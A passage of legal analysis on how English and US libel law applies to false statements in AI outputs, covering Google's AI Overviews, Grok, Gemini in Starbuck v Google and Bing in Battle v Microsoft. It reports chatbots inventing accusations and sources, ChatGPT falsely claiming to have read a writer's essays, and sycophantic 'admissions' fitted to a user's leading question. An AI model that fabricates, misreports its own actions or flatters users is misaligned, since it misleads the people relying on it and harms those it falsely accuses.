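He found that the cases Google cited did not support its argument that linking to correct information cancels a defamatory statement. A reader would discover the contradiction only by opening the Wikipedia page, and "many ordinary users" would have no reason to do so. He also held that a citation makes a statement more credible, because it suggests that the overview is summarising verifiable facts and that more research "is not required".

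This is the best part of the ruling. A footnote in a book reassures readers who never look it up, and a link beside a generated sentence probably does the same. Under the repetition rule, naming Wikipedia would probably not help Google in England either, and in Keene's case the attribution was itself false.

Durkin's distinction between Keene's case and *Walters* is less convincing. He reasoned that Riehl had gone to a language model to generate "work product", while someone who types a name into Google wants factual information. But Riehl wanted factual information too, about a lawsuit, and someone who sees the heading "AI Overview" can tell that AI produced the text, whatever they were looking for. Durkin's stronger point was that Riehl had received several signs that this particular answer was unreliable. A person using a chatbot that searches the web and cites its sources may receive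 no such signs, so much of Durkin's reasoning could also apply to chatbots.

#### The amended complaint

Keene filed a new version of his complaint on 14 October. Bot Mutiny reports his allegation that the life sentence in Butner reappeared in an overview on 15 June 2026, about a year after his first complaints. He also alleges that Google called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. In another September overview, he had a ten-year sentence for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. Keene says he never sold guns and was never charged with a weapons offence.

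The dates matter because Keene must prove actual malice, since the court treats him as a public figure to a limited extent. Walters failed to show that anyone at OpenAI knew ChatGPT would probably accuse him falsely. Keene can point to a specific falsehood that Google had apologised for and then, on his account, displayed again. That is much better evidence, though Google may answer that it tried and failed to prevent the error. The allegation also supports the Munich court's view that an overview that has disappeared may return.

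The newer statements are weaker than the original ones. Keene did receive a ten-year sentence in a drugs case, so a court may think only the references to weapons add much. The complaint seeks at least $2.5 million on its first page and what appears to be $250 million later. Google had not responded when Bot Mutiny reported on the complaint the next day.

### How many people open the sources?

Durkin and the Munich judges both assumed that many users would not open the links. The best-known evidence comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. According to a summary by Malwarebytes, a security software company, people clicked on an ordinary search result about 15% of the time on pages without an AI summary and about 8% of the time on pages with one. Pew found that they opened a source cited in the AI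 summary on about 1% of visits to pages that had one.

If 1,000 people see a false overview and behave like the people in Pew's study, about 10 will open one of its sources, about 80 will open an ordinary result, and at least 900 will open neither. Some of those 900 may notice a contradiction in the text beneath other links, but Pew's figures don't measure that.

The study does not prove that summaries cause people to click less. Google shows them more often for some kinds of search than for others, and people who ask simple questions may not need to open another page anyway. This is a serious limitation for a newspaper trying to prove that AI Overviews have reduced its traffic. It matters less in libel, because a false summary can do damage whether people ignore the links because of it or would have ignored them anyway.

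Pew's figures have other limits as evidence about defamation. They cover every kind of search, and someone who reads that an acquaintance has murdered three women may be far more likely to investigate than someone looking up a recipe, while an employer with 50 candidates may be less likely to. Clicks also don't show what people believed. The figures date from March 2025 and may be out of date, because Google changes the product continually.

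Even a reader who opens the source may not find a correction as specific as the one in the *News of the World*. The law firm's article in the Munich case was about someone else, so it contained no denial of the claims about the publishers. A reader would have had to read it through, notice that the publishers' names were missing, and conclude that the overview was wrong. Some might have supposed instead that the firm was describing the same people under another name, especially as they had read in the overview that the company often changed its name.

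Keene's Wikipedia page was a better antidote, because a reader who learned that he had been an informant would probably realise that he was not the killer. But the page did not mention the overview's error. Google could make such sources more effective by showing the relevant passage beside the claim.

### What an English court could do with the figures

Suppose an AI Overview states that a surgeon lost her licence after a patient died, and links to a tribunal's decision that cleared her. An English judge would have to decide whether the ordinary reasonable reader opened the link. If so, the decision is part of what that reader read and probably removes the defamatory meaning. The surgeon would then lose her libel claim, even if Google's records show that only one person in a hundred opened the link.

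She could not use Pew's study to avoid this, because evidence about actual readers is inadmissible on natural and ordinary meaning. Under the single meaning rule, even a finding that 99% of people had read the text one way and 1% another would not settle which reading was right. The exclusion saves the parties from paying for rival surveys and prevents a text's meaning from changing with people's habits.

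It is harder to defend for links. Whether readers would open one is a question about their behaviour, and judges may be poor guides to that because checking sources is part of their job. Nicklin's approach in *Poulter* would probably lead to the right result for the surgeon even without the figures, since the overview makes sense without the link. A judge might also accept as common knowledge that few people open the sources, as Vos did in Vince's data protection claim about newspaper readers who stop at headlines. But *Charleston* would still be an obstacle if the judge thought a reasonable reader *ought* to check.

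The evidence becomes admissible when the court considers serious harm, which under *Lachaux* depends on the actual impact of the words. Pew's study would support an inference that most readers never saw the tribunal's decision. Google's own records would be much better evidence, because they could show how many people saw this overview and how many opened the link. Google could rely on the same records if they showed that hardly anyone saw the overview, or that most readers went on to learn the truth.

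It also matters who read the overviews. Keene alleges that relatives, friends and acquaintances saw the ones that said he had received a life sentence. In England, their evidence would help prove that Google had published the words, but it would be poor evidence of harm, since people close to him presumably knew that he was not in prison. A film producer who had never met him would be a better witness on harm.

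Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, noticed a sharp fall in sales and asked former customers why they had cancelled, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025). They said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued the company. Wolf River sued Google, and this appears to be the case that The Volokh Conspiracy reports a federal court sent back to the Minnesota state courts because Google had missed a deadline. In England, those customers could testify about why they had cancelled, which would help the company prove serious financial loss.

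## Grok in Hamburg and Starbuck v Google: whose statement is the output?

Readers can take a sentence as a statement of fact without knowing who is responsible for it, but a claimant needs someone to sue. New Law Journal's *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount* (2026) summarises the lawyer Mary Young's analysis of false advice from chatbots. On her analysis, AI systems are not legal persons, so claimants must instead attribute liability to the companies that develop, operate or deploy them.

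The Munich judges attributed the AI Overviews to Google because its software had composed them. Eight months earlier, a Hamburg court had taken two sentences to hold xAI responsible for a post by its chatbot Grok. A Delaware judge has since let a much larger claim against Google proceed without deciding whose statements the outputs were.

### Grok's list of state-funded organisations

Campact is a German association that organises political campaigns. On 6 August 2025 the account @grok, through which Grok answers people publicly on X, replied in German to another user with a list of institutions that supposedly relied heavily on state funding. Campact was fourth, with a note that a high proportion of its money came from the federal government. The reply cited *Tagesschau*, a television news programme, and reports from the German parliament. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, Campact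 does not even have tax-privileged status.

The Hamburg Regional Court granted Campact an interim injunction on 23 September without an oral hearing. In LG Hamburg (2025), the court found that an average reader would take the output to mean that Campact received public money, which Campact denied. Because the allegation was damaging in its context, xAI had to show that it was true, but offered nothing to support it. The court therefore treated the allegation as a false statement of fact.

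The judges did not think users of X would discount the account's statements just because an AI had written the post. Grok's own output described its statements as based on facts, so the judges expected users to give them particular weight. They held xAI responsible for the statements because it operated the account. By presenting them there, xAI had "in any event" made them its own.

German courts usually speak of a defendant making a statement its own when someone else made the statement first. The Hamburg judges' words "in any event" (*jedenfalls*) left open whether Grok's post had been xAI's statement from the beginning, because adopting it was enough. The Munich court later went further and treated the output as the defendant's own statement from the beginning.

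The order is weak authority because xAI did not contest the facts, the court valued the dispute at only €10,000, and its reasoning about AI takes up three short paragraphs. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*, a law firm's summary, adds that the court accepted jurisdiction because the post was in German and aimed at German users, not simply because Grok was available in Germany.

The reasoning also depends on the fact that Grok's public replies appear under the chatbot's own name on an account that xAI runs, much like posts by a press office. A private chat has no such account, but the developer still presents the replies in its own app, so a court could extend the reasoning to most chatbots without much difficulty. It would be harder to extend to a developer that only supplies a model to another company, because the other company presents the replies.

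### Starbuck v Google: 22 outputs

Robby Starbuck is an American filmmaker, journalist and activist. In December 2023 he learned that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist. He complained on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024, after he complained on X again, she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. By then Google had merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini.

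Starbuck also sued Meta over false statements by its chatbot, and they settled in August 2025. He wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August that year, and its legal department received both letters. In October he sued Google in Delaware over 22 outputs, all dated after the second letter.

*Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) lists the statements. Nine concerned rape, sexual assault or other sexual misconduct. Four placed Starbuck at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Others falsely attributed criminal convictions to him or reported accusations by an ex-wife who did not exist. The last was that he had shot a man in the leg with a 9mm handgun and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Google does not contend that any of this is true.

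Starbuck alleges that Google's software invented its sources as well. An invented source makes an accusation more believable and leaves him with no original accuser to sue. Many of the outputs were only reports that other people had accused him, but that would help Google little in England because of the repetition rule.

#### What Google assumed

Google asked Judge Adams to dismiss the claim before either side had gathered evidence. In a footnote to its brief, it assumed for this application that AI output "can be defamatory". Adams considered only the issues the parties had raised, and expressed no view on whether defamation claims over AI output are viable. The ruling is therefore not authority that Gemini's output is Google's statement, although people may well cite it as if it were.

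Google argued instead that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damage. Adams rejected all three arguments on 24 July 2026. Under Delaware law, a claim survives this stage if the claimant could conceivably win, even if that is improbable. On damage, for example, it was enough that Starbuck described his fear of an attack on himself or his family.

On publication, Google complained that Starbuck had not identified who received the outputs or in what circumstances. He had alleged that his children and colleagues received them, and he described two strangers who approached him in 2025. One asked whether the assault allegations in a Google AI tool's output were true, and the other believed he had taken part in the riot. Adams held that Starbuck did not have to name them yet, though his lawyer admitted that finding them might be a problem later.

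Google relied on *Walters*, but the Georgia judge in that case ruled after the parties had gathered evidence, and Delaware law does not require anyone to have believed the statement. Google also pointed to its disclaimers, but Adams declined to consider their effect without evidence of which warnings had appeared to which users.

### The chatbot's "admissions"

Starbuck's complaint also relied on what Google's software had generated about itself. According to one output, the software had given false information about him to 2,843,917 unique users. According to another, it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" designed to damage people Google's executives disagreed with politically.

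Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to treat the software's output about him as false and its output about Google as true. Adams replied that dismissing the figure would mean inferring that the software's output was never true, and at this stage inferences had to favour Starbuck. The software might have kept track of its users, counted them correctly, and given the figure without Starbuck manipulating it.

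Adams took the same approach to the alleged bias. Adams accepted it was possible that the software could examine its own programming, had found that Google designed it to defame people like Starbuck, and had reported this accurately. Adams called the theory "sensational" but left it for the parties to investigate.

That follows from Delaware's low threshold, but it is no reason to treat such output as reliable. Unless Google had connected the model to its usage records, the model had no count to draw on. An exact seven-digit number is weak evidence of a real count, because a model can generate a precise number as easily as a vague one. ChatGPT, for example, gave Fred Riehl a case number for a lawsuit that did not exist.

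Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss an example from 2025, when the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. It said it would judge them by reading them "the same way an editor or agent would". When she doubted that it was reading them, it said it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had not written. Later it apologised and said it could usually open articles on one website but not on another, though it had not read the essays on either.

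A chatbot is especially unreliable when the user suggests the answer. Stone and Stojnić describe *sycophancy*, chatbots' tendency to give replies that fit what the user believes or wants. It seems to be a side effect of training models on human ratings, because people often prefer replies that agree with them. If someone asks a chatbot whether its makers designed it to destroy his reputation, it may answer yes only because the question suggested it. Google alleges that manipulative prompts produced the "admission" of bias, so the parties should examine the prompts early.

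#### Assertion, evidence or neither?

Even if the 22 accusations are Google's statements, the two admissions need not be Google's confessions, because a publisher can be responsible for words without vouching for them. Suppose a disgruntled printer slips the sentence "Our editor invents his stories" into a newspaper. The newspaper has published the sentence and may have to pay the editor damages, but nobody would treat it as the newspaper's confession. A confession is credible because the person making it is in a position to know, and would not normally say something so damaging unless it were true. Neither reason applies to a model that generates text about its maker's motives.

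So even if Google is the publisher of everything Gemini generates, the admissions are at most leads to investigate. Starbuck needs the software to have been wrong 22 times and right in its two admissions. That is possible, since software that is often wrong can sometimes be right, but Starbuck needs some independent reason to believe the admissions. Google's usage records could support the one about the number of users, and its internal documents the one about bias.

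The outputs are much better evidence of what the software does than of why. If it kept producing the same accusations after Starbuck's letters, the outputs prove that. The letters are also his more promising way to prove actual malice, which American law requires him to show on the part of the people at Google responsible for the publication. Adams thought it possible that the letters had identified the same false statements and had reached those people, who then did nothing.

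The Hamburg court treated Grok's claim to rely on facts as relevant to how much users would trust its posts, whether or not the claim was true. An English judge could take a similar claim into account if it appeared in the same chat as the accusation.

In England, the number of users would be relevant to serious harm. Even if the chatbot's figure of 2,843,917 is correct, it covers everyone who received something false about Starbuck, and he would still have to show roughly how many saw each accusation. Tedone notes that generated output can vary substantially between users, which makes the extent of publication hard to establish. *Inevitable Errors* (Lidsky and Daves, 2025) suggests requiring developers to keep search records for a limited time so that claimants can prove the damage to their reputations, and those records would be a far better source than the chatbot.

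### Can a sentence accuse someone if nobody meant it?

Google assumed that AI output can be defamatory, but the American law professor Dan Burk argues in *Asemic Defamation, or, the Death of the AI Speaker* (2024) that it cannot. Asemic writing is an art form that looks like handwriting but contains no words. According to an article in Lawfare, Burk compares generated text to patterns in clouds or the sound in a seashell, in which people may find a meaning that nobody put there. In the teaching notes *AI and Defamation*, Grimmelmann calls this "the most pungent argument" that AI output is not meaningful enough to defame anyone.

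Burk's view has respectable support in philosophy. In 1957 Paul Grice proposed that someone who tells you something intends you to believe it, and intends you to believe it partly because you recognise that intention. If all meaning depends on intentions like these, and a language model has none, its output means nothing.

Stone and Stojnić disagree. They argue that when Anthropic's chatbot Claude answers a question with "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its usual meaning and is true. In their view, the conventions of language can give a sentence a meaning that differs from what the speaker had in mind, so a chatbot's sentence can have meaning even if the chatbot has no mind. They call meaning "a low bar", and a meaningful text may still be inaccurate or useless.

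They also point out that people who complain about hallucinations already assume that the output means something, since meaningless output could not be false. ChatGPT's invented quotations were wrong because the words referred to Guinzburg's essays and described them falsely.

English libel law doesn't have to choose between these theories. Burk thinks readers supply the meaning of generated text, and English judges have long defined the meaning of every publication by what a reader would take from it. The correspondent who made up Artemus Jones did not mean the barrister of that name, and the *Daily Mirror* did not mean to accuse Mrs Cassidy of anything, but their intentions were irrelevant. If words can have a defamatory meaning without a defamatory intention, it is hard to see why they need any intention behind them.

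The clouds are still a useful example, but they illustrate the lack of a publisher. If the wind arranged pebbles into the words "Marsh is a thief", any English reader would understand them, but Marsh would have no claim because nobody had published them. A chatbot is different because a company built it to answer questions and offers it to the public.

The Lawfare article makes a related argument from American free speech law. AI companies influence the output by choosing the training data and using human feedback to modify the results, so the article concludes that they have the same constitutional rights as publishers who set a newspaper's editorial direction. This argument is awkward for a company, because the more it claims the rights of an editor, the harder it becomes to deny that it published anything.

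#### Meaning and knowledge

In *The Defamation Machine*, Grimmelmann (2024) separates the question of whether an AI can produce meaning from whether it can have knowledge. American courts must also answer the second question, because a public figure must prove actual malice. Grimmelmann thinks lawyers can answer both without accepting what philosophers say about minds. He writes that the law already shows "a healthy artificiality about artificial persons", and that if corporations can be human enough to commit defamation, computers can be too.

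The comparison with a corporation works well for meaning but less well for knowledge. A court can decide what a corporation knew by looking for employees who knew it, and Starbuck will have to find such people at Google, but a model has no employees. A court could invent a rule about when a model "knows" something, for instance when its search results contradict its answer, but the court would then have to explain why that should count as the company's knowledge.

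*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Eugene Volokh's argument that courts have historically allowed defamation claims over mistakes in the design or operation of machines, even though no human intended to make the statement. It concludes that a model's creator will be liable if a defective design led to the publication. This reasoning fits American law, which usually requires fault, better than English libel law, which does not.

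### Who is asserting it?

Philosophers also disagree about whether chatbots *assert* anything. To assert something is to put it forward as true, which is more than producing a meaningful sentence. Someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone produces a meaningful sentence but doesn't assert it. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives this example and sets out the arguments on both sides.

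One reason to think chatbots can make assertions is that people use them because their output is often informative, and some training seems to give it the function of informing people. Another is that they appear to switch between stating facts, asking questions and telling stories, and will defend or withdraw a statement when a user challenges it. But they may lack the understanding, beliefs and intentions that assertion requires.

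Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn add an objection about sanctions, arguing that a speaker can assert something only if losing credibility would be bad for that speaker. They imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report inaccurate readings. The thermometer responds to criticism, but losing credibility would not be bad for it, so it is not asserting the temperature. They think the same is true of current chatbots.

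#### The maker as the speaker

Philip Nickel argues that responsibility for artificial speech lies "either with persons or companies, or with nobody at all". He draws an analogy with a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. Although she speaks to the shopkeeper, the request is her father's.

This *proxy* theory is the closest philosophical equivalent to holding a developer responsible. Williams and Bayne object that the father is an obvious source of the request, while a general-purpose chatbot's reply usually has no such person behind it. Nobody at Google wanted to tell anyone that Starbuck had shot a man. The theory works better for another of their examples, in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and endorses all the fines in advance.

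The Hamburg ruling treats xAI rather like that police department. xAI ran the account and presented whatever Grok posted there, so the court attributed the post to xAI without asking whether anyone had approved it. But a police department presumably wants drivers to treat its fines as official, while AI companies warn users not to rely on their output.

For some philosophers, that refusal might decide the matter. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) accepts that output may count as a proxy assertion when people authorise or adopt it. Citing other philosophers, it adds that such output can justify a belief only where someone accepts responsibility for it. The law has no reason to make responsibility voluntary in this way, just as it does not let a newspaper escape a libel claim by printing a general warning.

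The argument about sanctions also gives a court a practical reason to hold a chatbot's developer responsible. A chatbot may face no sanction for a false accusation, but its developer can lose customers or have to pay damages, and so has an incentive to prevent a repetition, as well as some ability to do so. This does not prove that the developer asserted anything.

#### Make-believe and toddlers

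Fintan Mallory suggests that people who talk to chatbots are playing a game of make-believe, with the chatbot as a prop. A developer might argue from this that readers do not take the replies as fact. But people can pretend that someone is speaking to them and still believe what is said. For example, a driver can pretend that a satnav's voice belongs to a person and still follow its directions.

Williams and Bayne reject Mallory's theory because it treats chatbots as no closer to real speakers than calculators are. They call chatbots *proto-asserters*, like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. The toddler has some of the abilities needed for assertion and is still developing others. This is a sensible description of an uncertain case, but it doesn't much help a judge, who must decide whether a company published a particular sentence.

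The output may affect a reader in the same way whichever theory is right. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) describes the argument that a chatbot's "quasi-assertion" can pass on information just as a person's assertion does, even if the chatbot has no beliefs. A quasi-assertion can pass on false information in the same way.

### Responsibility under English law

An English judge would therefore begin with what the developer did. It trained the model and often also runs the service that delivers the replies. Whether this makes it a publisher is unsettled, because the decisions on search engines differ, but the developer's beliefs about the claimant are irrelevant to that question. Binns and Edwards note that only some of the defences depend on intention.

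Copyright law offers a precedent for assigning responsibility without finding a human writer. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated literary work is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. The section does not apply to libel, and the Defamation Act 1996 defines "author" separately, but section 9(3) shows that Parliament can attribute text to someone who did not compose it. Both the developer and the user who typed the prompt could claim to have made the arrangements, so it is still arguable which of them is the author under this rule.

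Lidsky and Daves would give developers more protection. They regard some hallucinations as inevitable and even desirable, and want defamation law to leave "breathing space" for them. A developer that warned its users and kept the required records would count as a distributor, like a bookshop, rather than a publisher. Users who carelessly spread a false accusation would be treated like journalists who relied on a bad source.

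The requirement to keep records is attractive, but the comparison with a bookshop fails for the same reason as the older distributor defences. Nobody else wrote the accusations against Starbuck, so he might have no one to sue unless a user had repeated them.

### Where the defendant's mind matters again

Meaning does not depend on what a publisher thought, but two of the main defences in the Defamation Act 2013 do. UK Human Rights Blog considers both unlikely to succeed for fabricated AI output, because an AI cannot prove that it believed anything. The conclusion is probably right, but the reason needs correcting, because the belief that matters under the Act is the defendant's, and the defendant would be a company.

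#### Honest opinion

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a councillor deserves re-election. The reply accurately reports that she missed nine of her last ten meetings, and adds, "She is too lazy for the job." The remark is an opinion, the reply indicates its basis, and an honest person could hold that opinion on those facts, so the reply meets the three conditions a defendant must prove under section 3.

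Under section 3(5), the councillor can still defeat the defence by showing that the developer did not hold the opinion. The burden of proof is on her, but she could probably discharge it easily, because nobody at the company had heard of her. The developer might reply that the rule exists to catch insincere critics, and that having no opinion is different from expressing a false one. This is a fair point about the rule's purpose, but the words "did not hold the opinion" cover a company that has never considered the matter.

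Section 3(6) makes an exception for statements that the defendant published but "another person", whom the Act calls the author, made. The defence then fails only if the defendant knew, or ought to have known, that the author did not hold the opinion. This lets a newspaper print a columnist's views without sharing them.

| Where the opinion came from | Whose opinion matters under section 3? | Likely result for the developer |
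|---|---|---|
| The chatbot quotes a named columnist | The columnist's | The defence survives unless the developer knew or ought to have known that the columnist was insincere |
| The model composes the opinion itself | The developer's, because a model is not "another person" | The claimant can probably defeat the defence |
| The developer instructs the model to express a view its managers hold | The developer's | The defence may succeed if the other conditions are met |

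The second result is odd because a columnist could call the councillor lazy on the same facts and have a defence, while the developer would have none for an identical sentence. One justification is that the defence protects people's freedom to say what they think, and nobody here was doing that. But readers can judge the criticism against the missed meetings whoever wrote it. If Parliament wanted chatbots to be able to evaluate public figures, it could disapply section 3(5) for generated opinions and keep the requirement that an honest person could have held them.

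The third row implies that in an English claim like Starbuck's, proof that executives had deliberately built their hostility into the software might help Google defend an output that merely expressed a harsh opinion, because someone at the company would actually have held that opinion. It would not help with the 22 outputs Starbuck sued over, which were mostly false statements of fact. In America, the same proof would seriously harm Google's defence because it would help to establish actual malice.

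#### Public interest

Section 4 protects a statement on a matter of public interest if the defendant reasonably believed that publishing *that statement* was in the public interest. It can cover a false statement of fact, so it may be more useful to a developer than honest opinion. The defendant must prove both that it held the belief and that the belief was reasonable.

A developer may sincerely believe that offering a chatbot serves the public, but it is difficult to turn that belief about the product into a belief about a sentence nobody at the company had read. English courts decide what words meant by how a reader would understand them, but they judge the defendant's honesty by the meaning it intended to convey, as the Court of Appeal explained in *Economou v de Freitas* (2018). When a model composed the sentence, there is no intended meaning to consider.

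The position could change after a complaint. If staff reviewed a statement about a politician and decided to let the chatbot repeat it, they could form the necessary belief. They would then have to show that the belief was reasonable, which would be hard if the chatbot was the only source for the statement. A journalist who published the chatbot's answer would face the same problem, because she could hold the belief but would have little to justify it unless she had checked the answer.

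The defence of truth avoids these problems. If a chatbot generates a statement that a treasurer stole money, the developer can defend the claim by proving the theft, even if nobody at the company knew about it at the time.

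## Battle v Microsoft: the headline-and-photograph rule applied to a generated paragraph

In May 2023 Jeffery Battle, an American air force veteran who runs a business and teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, was promoting his autobiography, *The Aerospace Professor*. People who searched for his name on Microsoft's Bing saw a generated summary above the results. It began with his nickname, his companies, his military service, his university post and his degrees. It then continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison", for seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States.

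The prisoner was Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had tried to join the Taliban soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Browning (2026), a retired Texas judge, quotes the whole summary in *Libel by Chatbot?*; it linked to a Wikipedia page about Jeffrey Battle. The international law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, in *AI & Your Business* (2024), calls the error "libel by juxtaposition" because it makes true information about two people look like information about one.

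Battle reported the error through Bing's complaints system. According to Browning, the false results disappeared at various times but came back at other web addresses. A lawyer's letter that June did not settle the matter. On 7 July Battle, representing himself, sued Microsoft in Maryland for $25 million.

### How the American case ended

Microsoft asked the court to send the dispute to arbitration. Battle had opened a Microsoft account in December 2003, and Microsoft's terms required American customers to arbitrate any dispute about its services, including Bing. *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024) records Microsoft's evidence that Battle clicked to accept updated terms on 12 October 2023, three months after he sued. Battle did not answer these arguments in substance. On 23 October 2024 Judge Lydia Kay Griggsby of the US District Court for the District of Maryland ordered arbitration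 and suspended the lawsuit, without deciding what the summary meant.

Eugene Volokh points out that a company's contract with its users does not bind the person defamed. That did not help Battle, because he was also a customer, as many people defamed by a large company's software will be. But Microsoft's clause covered only people who lived in the United States or had their main place of business there, so it would not have stopped an English claimant.

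### The summary under English law

No English judge has considered Bing's summary, so how English law would apply to it is a matter of analysis. Suppose Battle lived and worked in Bristol, and people in England read the words Browning quotes.

A court would easily find that the summary meant the professor had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States. That is a level 1 meaning, the most serious of the Chase levels. Readers would reach it largely because of the word "However", which makes sense only if both halves of the summary are about the same man. The word also presents the combination as a surprising fact about one person, so readers are less likely to suspect that the summary has confused two people, as they otherwise might because universities do not usually employ convicted terrorists.

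The whole-publication rule would help Battle. In *Charleston* the actors wanted the court to consider the headline and photographs alone, because the text removed their damaging meaning. Microsoft would want the court to consider the sentence about prison alone, because it is true of Jeffrey Leon Battle. The rule prevents both, because the ordinary reasonable reader reads the whole publication. That reader would read the sentence about prison together with the career details before it, and those details make the sentence defamatory of the professor.

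A guilty plea and an eighteen-year sentence are matters of fact that court records can confirm or disprove, so the honest opinion defence would not be available. Browning considers the objection that nobody should take the output of a predictive algorithm as fact. He replies that AI companies stress their products' unreliability when it suits them but boast about the same products' high scores on the American bar exam.

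Some errors affect only the seriousness of an allegation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes claims against Google and X by Sergii Grybniak, whom the American financial regulator had accused of fraud over a sale of crypto tokens. A court found that he had not registered the sale properly but did not decide whether he had committed fraud, and he settled without admitting it. According to the AI outputs he complains of, a federal court had held him responsible for deception. The outputs were plainly about Grybniak, so an English judge would focus on whether they meant that he was guilty or only that the regulator had accused him. In Battle's case the allegation is clearly serious, and Microsoft's better argument would be that it was about someone else.

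### Two people with one name

The *Daily Express* reported that "Harold Newstead, 30-year-old Camberwell man", had gone to prison for bigamy. This was true of a barman in Camberwell, a district of London. But another Harold Newstead, also about 30, worked in his father's hairdressing business there. He sued and, according to The Spectator (1939), testified that many of his friends had thought the report was about him.

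The newspaper argued that it had written about the barman and told the truth. The Court of Appeal held that this was no defence, as the case note *Newstead v London Express Newspaper Ltd* explains. Words true of one person can still defame another if reasonable readers would take them to refer to him. Sir Wilfrid Greene, the Master of the Rolls, thought that the publisher, not the innocent person, should bear the risk of a coincidence. At the trial, the jury could not agree on whether reasonable people would think the report referred to the hairdresser, and valued his damages at one farthing, a quarter of an old penny.

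*The Spectator* called the law "hard" and "unreasonable", because a newspaper reporting on a Mr Jones would have to describe him so fully that nobody could confuse him with any other Mr Jones. Lord Justice du Parcq took a less strict view. He thought a jury might well have to assume that a reasonable reader knows two people in a district can share a name, and notices any detail that does not fit the claimant. A publisher who describes the right person precisely may therefore avoid liability, although care alone is not a defence.

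Battle's claim would be easier than Newstead's. Newstead's friends had to guess which of two men the newspaper meant, while Bing's summary identified Battle by his nickname, his company and his university. The conviction did not fit him, but treating that as a clue that the summary meant someone else would defeat every claim over a false accusation. Battle and the convicted man spell their first names differently, but the sentence about prison used only the surname, so du Parcq's attentive reader could not have noticed the difference there.

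*Newstead* would matter more if Bing had answered a search for "Jeffery Battle" with an accurate paragraph about the prisoner that didn't mention aerospace. Every sentence would have been true of the prisoner, but someone who had just typed the professor's name might reasonably have taken "Battle" to mean the professor. If the paragraph had begun with the prisoner's full name and the year of his crime, Microsoft could have argued that it had been as precise as du Parcq wanted.

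### A photograph of someone else

*O'Shea v. MGN Ltd and others* (2001), a case in the England and Wales High Court, arose from an advertisement for a pornographic internet service that the *Sunday Mirror* ran in the summer of 2000. The advertisement included a photograph of a model who had consented to its use. Kerry O'Shea, a 24-year-old woman with no connection to the service, looked so much like the model that relatives and a family friend thought the picture was of her.

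Mr Justice Morland accepted that, on cases such as *Newstead*, a jury could find that the advertisement referred to O'Shea, even though the newspaper had never heard of her. But he ended her claim because he thought liability for lookalikes would restrict freedom of expression more than the European Convention on Human Rights allows. A newspaper could in theory have discovered the real Artemus Jones or the second Harold Newstead, but it could not discover whether the person in a photograph had a double. Morland also saw no pressing need for such liability, because the lawyers had found only two similar cases anywhere in the previous century.

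Microsoft might argue that checking every generated sentence against everyone with a similar name is just as impossible. That has some force for a product that answers enormous numbers of questions, but Morland treated names differently because publishers can look them up. Bing had linked to the page that showed the prisoner's middle name and the different spelling. Once Battle complained, Microsoft knew about the confusion and could no longer compare itself to a newspaper that had no way of knowing.

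Under the Defamation Act 1996, an innocent publisher can resolve a claim by making an *offer of amends*, which means publishing a correction and an apology and offering compensation. Press Gazette notes that this procedure replaced an older defence for unintentional defamation. The procedure suits a newspaper, which can print the apology where many of the same readers will see it. Microsoft would have to trace the people who had searched for Battle, or show the correction to people who search for him later, most of whom never saw the mistake.

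### Publication and serious harm

Microsoft would rely on Eady's ruling about Google's extracts in *Designtechnica* to deny that it had published the summary. But those extracts came from a forum, whereas Bing's software itself added the word "However", as far as the quoted text shows, and that word is largely what made the summary defamatory. Battle could also cite *Tamiz* for the period after his complaints, although Microsoft's removal of some results would count in its favour.

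Bing's chatbot ran on a model trained by OpenAI, but Battle sued only Microsoft, which had offered the product to readers. He would probably do the same in England, because what Microsoft displayed is easier to prove than what OpenAI contributed.

Battle would find it harder to prove serious harm. A judge could infer some harm because the allegation was very grave and anyone who searched for his name might have been thinking of buying his book or hiring him. But his American complaint relied partly on his own decision to stop marketing the book, which doesn't show that anyone else thought less of him, only that he took the error seriously. It would be much better evidence if, for example, a university had withdrawn an invitation after reading the summary.

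Proving who had read a false output was also a problem for Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told users that he had gone to prison for bribery that he had in fact helped to expose. He threatened to sue OpenAI but never did. Browning reports that the cost of a claim and the difficulty of proving how many people had seen the statement contributed to his decision. By then a newer version of ChatGPT was describing him correctly.

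### Moving the correction

Bing's summary contained no correction. Suppose that the software had also generated this sentence:

> The man who went to prison was Jeffrey Leon Battle, who is not the professor.

This is as specific as the explanation in the *News of the World*, and it answers the allegation it accompanies. Whether it would protect Microsoft depends mainly on where it appears. The table also covers a general warning and a misplaced photograph.

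| Change to the output | Does *Charleston* give an answer? | Likely winner on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Correction in the next sentence | Yes | Microsoft |
| Correction at the end of a long answer | Yes, although the layout could matter | Microsoft |
| Correction behind a collapsed source link | Only after the judge decides whether the reader opened it | Battle |
| Correction only after a follow-up question | Not for the first reply | Battle |
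| General warning under the text box | Yes | Battle |
| The professor's photograph beside accurate text about the prisoner | Yes, but the text does not explain the photograph | Battle |

#### In the same reply

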